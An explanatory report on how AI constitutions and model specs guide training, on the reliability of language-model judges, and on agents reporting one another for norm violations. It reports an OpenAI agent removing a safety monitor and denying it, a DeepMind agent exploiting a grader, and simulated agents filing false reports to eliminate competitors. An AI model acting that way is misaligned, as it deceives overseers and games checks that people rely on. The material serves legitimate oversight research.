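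Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote the current version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. Several versions of Claude, the company's language model, are listed as authors, so models have helped to write the principles that shape their successors. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and wants all other training and guidance to be consistent with it. The constitution applies to the general-access models, but not to some specialised ones.

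Anthropic is fairly explicit about the role of this document in training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls it a crucial part of the process. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data:

- material that helps it learn and understand the constitution
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant
- answers that fit its values
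- rankings of possible answers

Claude helps train its successors by ranking responses and by writing material for them to learn from, but it acts as a judge only when it ranks. Anthropic says its approach has changed significantly since it first trained Claude with Constitutional AI in 2023, so the 2022 paper on that method is not a reliable guide to how the rankings affect today's models.

OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's constitution is the Model Spec. OpenAI says it trains models toward the Spec and tests them against it, but describes it as "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec is written mainly for people, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. Different parts of the Spec require different training techniques, so a judge model may not have graded answers against every rule in it.

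Models fall short of the Spec partly because OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. OpenAI also says that training can't cover every situation and can accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring new methods to teach these values and will share results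 later. For now, the values are best read as a description of intended behaviour. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) gives a recent example of the gap between intended and actual behaviour: a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Dozens of employees have contributed text. The company also collects public feedback and says it has led to many changes. This process involves more people than having a few researchers choose 16 principles, but people outside OpenAI can only advise.

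Changes in wording can shift who has control. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October version of the spec moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. He also cites an opinion that this makes little practical difference because users could already do much the same. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a reader or a model what to do in hard cases. This would also matter for a model acting as a judge, which needs the most guidance where two values conflict.

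It is also unclear how far a few values can replace detailed rules. According to *C3AI*, Kundu and colleagues found that a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a chatbot relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour.

### Reliability on moral questions

Even a carefully written principle is of little use if the judge applies it badly, and researchers disagree about how well language models handle moral questions. In 2025, Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 dilemmas, each with a list of points that professional philosophers thought a good analysis should cover. Leading models' analyses covered only about 60–75% of those points.

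In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair because the philosophers wrote lists and the models wrote essays. For 100 of the dilemmas, they asked models to write lists instead and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

| Model | Covered by essay | Covered by list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
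| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (a small model) | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B (a smaller one) | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's requirement that the points be general. Rewriting the lists to meet it raised the models' essay scores by an average of 18.4 points. This is convincing evidence that the original scores were too low.

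The lists are relevant to judges because a judge has to know what to look for in an answer. But a small model covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the test is easy or lenient. A longer list has more chances to match the philosophers' points, and the measure doesn't penalise irrelevant points. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the relevant considerations from organising them into a reasonable answer. A judge that compares two answers has to weigh considerations against each other, and the lists are weaker evidence that a model can do this.

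Language models also did much of the checking. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' lists. They counted a point only if both a text-similarity measure and GPT-5.4 classed it as unique. GPT-5.4's own lists had the highest ratio of model-only to philosopher-only points, at 4.44 to 1, and the next highest was 2.88 to 1. Its lists may simply be better, but a person or an unrelated model should check this result.

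Zhu and Lazar review other comparisons with people, which have had mixed results. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people could attribute about as much moral expertise to a language model as to an expert ethicist. Grizzard and colleagues (2025) found that models' moral judgements correlated strongly with people's but agreed with them only weakly, because of stable biases. Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

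How much these errors matter depends on whether the judge compares answers or grades them one at a time. Suppose a judge marks every answer one point lower than people would. Its scores correlate perfectly with theirs, and it picks the same answer in every comparison, so the error doesn't affect a preference model trained on its choices. If the same judge grades single answers against a pass mark, it will fail some that people would accept.

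Sensitivity to irrelevant details is more dangerous because it can affect the scores of two answers to the same prompt differently. If a judge slightly favours a reassuring tone, the learner scores higher by sounding reassuring, whether or not its advice is good. Training then turns a small bias in the judge into a consistent habit in the learner, as may have happened with the stock phrases in Constitutional AI.

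A judge's agreement with people on a fixed set of examples can overstate its reliability in training, because the learner changes its answers in whatever direction raises its reward, including toward answers the judge overrates. Developers need people to check fresh samples of the trained learner's answers, particularly those with the highest scores.

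## Agents that report one another for breaking rules

A developer can have people check samples of its own chatbot's answers, but a platform where many companies and individuals run their own agents doesn't train those agents and may lack the resources to watch everything they do. The platform could instead let the agents report each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this with language models that competed against the agents they could accuse.

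### Three competitions with rules

| | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent does each round | Posts an advertisement for its product | Answers the same user request as a rival | Catches up to 100 fish from a shared lake |
| Reward | Votes from 64 simulated users | 1 for winning a vote among five simulated users | Number of fish caught |
| Basis for the norms | Meta's advertising policies | OpenAI's usage policies and terms | A UN code for responsible fishing |
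| Example of a norm | Don't misrepresent products | Don't enable illegal activity | Keep fish stocks healthy |
| Number of agents | 16 to 64 | 16 to 64 | 4 to 20 |

Each simulation lasts up to 15 rounds. The agents' prompts contain the norms and say that every agent is responsible for reporting violations. A report names another agent and gives a reason. An agent that the system removes takes no further turns and receives zero reward from then on.

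Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by training a language model further on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to the simulations. They trained the matching good agents on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they instead gave the good agents a friendly prompt and the bad agents one of three aggressive prompts. The mildest told the bad agents to win at all costs, and the most extreme told them to misuse the reports.

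The agents learn only from their prompts, which include their own observations and actions from the last five rounds, so they can notice what earned rewards and adjust. The penalties don't retrain the model. A removed agent can't learn from its removal, because it never acts again. The remaining agents see a list of removed agents, but not who reported them or whether anyone checked the reports. These agents get much less feedback than the learners in the electricity grid did.

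### False reports against competitors

In the simplest version, the system immediately removes any reported agent. Bad agents broke the norms more often than good ones, as the researchers had intended. Some also filed false reports against competitors. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code did this even though their training included nothing about reporting, and a second model trained the same way behaved similarly.

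On social media and among the chatbots, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In those settings, an agent can benefit from the removal of any competitor, whether or not that competitor follows the norms. In the fishery, the system removed bad agents faster than good ones, and the specially trained bad agents mostly filed accurate reports. An agent that catches too many fish leaves fewer for everyone, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the real offenders.

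This difference suggests that the specially trained agents were responding to their incentives rather than reporting at random. Some also wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to eliminate competition. The agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective and filed many false reports in the fishery too. That simulation collapsed within three rounds because the system had removed most of the agents.

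The chatbot simulation may have encouraged false reports by reminding agents to consider their position on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report. Ye and Steinhardt added this reminder because agents had rarely reported anyone in early trials. Good agents got the same reminder but filed a smaller share of false reports, so it can't fully explain the difference.

### A reliability score for accusers

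Ye and Steinhardt tried checking each report before acting on it. A very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, compared the accused agent's actions in the last three rounds with the norms. This protected good agents better, but every report required a check, and an agent whose report failed could file another. They also tried removing agents whose reports failed the check, but this punished honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate abuse.

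Their preferred method gives each agent a reliability score based on all its checked reports:

1. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3.
2. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to the accused agent's suspicion total.
3. Once that total reaches 2/3, the small model checks the accused agent.
4. If the model finds a clear violation, the system removes the accused agent and counts the reports as valid. Otherwise, it counts them as false.
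5. The system updates the scores of everyone who contributed to the total, then resets the total to zero.

The score is:

reliability = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of valid reports and f the number of false ones. The first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. The penalty therefore grows each time, as this invented sequence shows:

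| Event | Valid reports so far | False reports so far | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| One false report | 0 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Another false report | 0 | 2 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Six valid reports | 6 | 2 | 8/18 = 0.44 |
| Twelve more valid reports | 18 | 2 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

A new agent can trigger a check with a single report. After one false report, it needs support from another agent or has to report the same target again in a later round. The agent needs six valid reports to make up for one false report and 18 to make up for two.

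The growing penalty is meant to stop agents from hiding false reports among valid ones. If every false report added 1 to the denominator, two valid reports would offset each false one. An agent that filed 300 reports could then include 100 false ones and still end with its starting score, whereas with the growing penalty it could include only nine.

The score resembles the ratio that Ethicaa agents used to decide whom to trust, but it covers only an agent's reports. An agent that posts deceptive advertisements and never reports anyone therefore keeps its starting score. A false report reduces its author's influence but never gets the author removed. The system removes bad agents when others report them.

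Honest agents can lose influence too. If the small model wrongly rejects an accurate report, the reporter's score falls from 0.67 to 0.33, the same drop as if it had lied.

### Half as many wrongful removals

Ye and Steinhardt compared the methods by how many rule-breaking and rule-abiding agents each removed. Their best method removed rule-abiding agents at half the rate of the simplest version when both removed the same share of rule-breakers.

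The table gives a summary score for each method. Higher is better, and removing agents at random would score 1. The first three score columns are for the specially trained bad agents. The last column gives each method's worst result across all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

| Method | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
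| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Also remove authors of false reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability score, constant penalty | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability score, growing penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The growing penalty came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing agents that filed false reports worked best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, since they soon revealed themselves. The growing penalty is a reasonable choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

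The agents never see their reliability scores, so the improvement probably comes from ignoring unreliable accusers rather than from teaching them to be honest. Showing agents their scores might discourage false reports, but it could also help a dishonest agent work out how many it can make without being penalised. Ye and Steinhardt suggest testing milder penalties, such as temporary suspension, which would give an agent a chance to change its behaviour.

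### The judge that measured violations

Ye and Steinhardt used a more capable language model, GPT-5 mini, to decide which agents had really broken the norms. After the simulation, it examined each agent's recent actions and reasoning, and classified the agent as a rule-breaker if it found a single clear violation in any round. Its classifications matched those of a costlier judge based on GPT-5.4 for 89% of the agents on social media, 81% of the chatbots and 82% of the agents in the fishery.

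In most of the disagreements, only the more expensive judge found a violation. In the fishery, it found violations by 81 of the 218 agents that the cheaper judge had cleared. Some apparently wrongful removals may therefore have been justified, and some apparently false reports may have been accurate.

The two language models agree well enough to support the large differences between methods. But such models can be unreliable on moral questions, so a sample of verdicts from people would be a useful check. The agreement figures also don't measure the accuracy of the much smaller model that checked reports during the simulations.

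### Reports outside these simulations

Agents have also reported each other without a system designed for it. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the method spread within 27 minutes. *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* ("AI agents can now inform on each other"; Сизов, 2026) gives a final count of 24 whistleblowers and 14 cheaters. The whistleblowers checked the false proofs, warned other agents and complained to the organisers.

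Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) covers a new hotline that encourages agents to report each other. Сизов counts two such services, one created by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. If people investigate reports before acting, a false report should do less damage than it would under automatic removal. But investigators have limited time, so they may also need a way to tell which accusers are reliable.

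Too few reports can also be a problem. Reporting was voluntary in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, and they note that many violations may go unreported. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues had earlier proposed rewarding agents for monitoring each other on sites such as Wikipedia, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a violation. They drew on peer prediction, a family of methods that reward a report according to how well it predicts what others report. Such rewards could increase reporting, but agents might try to agree with each other instead of being accurate.

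### Rules found by automated search

People supplied the norms in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used an automated search to write the rules instead. Six language-model agents in two teams gathered materials on a small grid for 40 turns. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent that had contributed least. The researchers scored each set of rules by the result:

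stability = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

A language model received a set of rules and that set's results, then proposed an improved set. The system tested each new set in two simulations and kept promising ones for further changes. It repeated this for 30 rounds in three separate populations of rule sets, which occasionally exchanged their best members.

| Rules | Productivity | Conflict | Stability |
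|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage opponents and hoard resources | 26% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Five rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Seven rules found by the search | 91% | 0% | 0.556 |

The highest possible score was 0.6, because the overseer always eliminated four of the six agents. The top rule from the search was to deposit needed materials immediately. Agents told to be helpful and honest used 62% of their actions for communication and sharing, compared with 0.9% for agents under the rules found by the search.

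These results show that specific instructions can work much better than general principles, but the comparison gave the search an advantage. The human-designed set contained only three generic rules. Claude wrote its rules in one attempt, from a prompt that described the game without giving the formula for stability. The search could repeatedly test candidate rules against that formula.

Most of the rules found by the search are also about efficiency. The rule against violence permits retaliation, and its stated purpose is to protect the score. A search can find rules that satisfy a measure of social welfare, but someone has to choose the measure. Here the researchers decided that productivity should count for more than survival and that the weakest contributor should be eliminated.

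### Rules agreed by the agents

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules found by search with rules the agents made themselves. The agents that made their own rules started with none. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two changes, and all the agents then voted on the proposals without debate. The table gives average stability over ten runs.

| Environment | No rules | Agents' own rules | Searched rules |
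|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering materials on a grid | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Public goods game | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The searched rules were clearly better in the first two environments, but none of the differences in trading was statistically significant. Trading depends on what each partner privately wants, so a general rule may not help much.

The researchers then changed the incentives in the public goods game. Six players each receive ten tokens per round, and the system multiplies their contributions and divides the total equally among them. With a multiplier of 1.5, full contributions give everyone 60 × 1.5 ÷ 6 = 15 tokens. With a multiplier of 0.75, everyone gets 7.5, so they would have done better to keep their original ten.

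| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Searched rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The rules found by search required players to contribute all ten tokens every round, so they became the worst option when a lower multiplier meant that contributing destroyed value. A new search with the lower multiplier might have found better rules. The weakness comes from keeping old rules after conditions change, and designers could also do this with their own rules.

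The searched rules also told players to spend a token on punishing anyone who contributed less than the maximum. None of the 30 deliberating groups proposed that agents punish each other at their own expense. Niranjani and colleagues think this explains much of the difference in performance. But the paper's appendix reports no spending on punishment in any public goods run. The threat of punishment may have helped, but the instruction to contribute everything could have been enough on its own.

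In 29 of the 30 deliberating groups, the agents did adopt administrative penalties, such as a smaller share of resources for low contributors. But the simulation had no component that enforced these penalties, so they existed only as text in the agents' prompts.

### Laws that take effect

In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents shared a fishery and wrote laws as short computer programs, which the system carried out once a majority voted for them. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted to the end without anyone starving in 75% of runs with laws and 52.5% without them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the shares were 2.5% with laws and 0% without them.

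Agents often proposed laws to remove members so that the rest could survive, then voted those laws down. Rehm tested how much the presentation of such a law affected the vote. The same law won 8% of the votes when a preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap. Telling them that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points.

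Human designers therefore still make many of the decisions when agents write the laws. They decide what a law can change, how many votes it needs and what the voters see. If they use a search to find rules, they also choose the score it maximises and the conditions in which it tests the rules.

Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the methods by starting with searched rules and letting agents amend them as conditions change. People could also review the amendments. Kumar and colleagues point out that people can read and edit their rules. A designer who knew that the multiplier had fallen to 0.75 could spot the instruction to contribute ten tokens and delete it.
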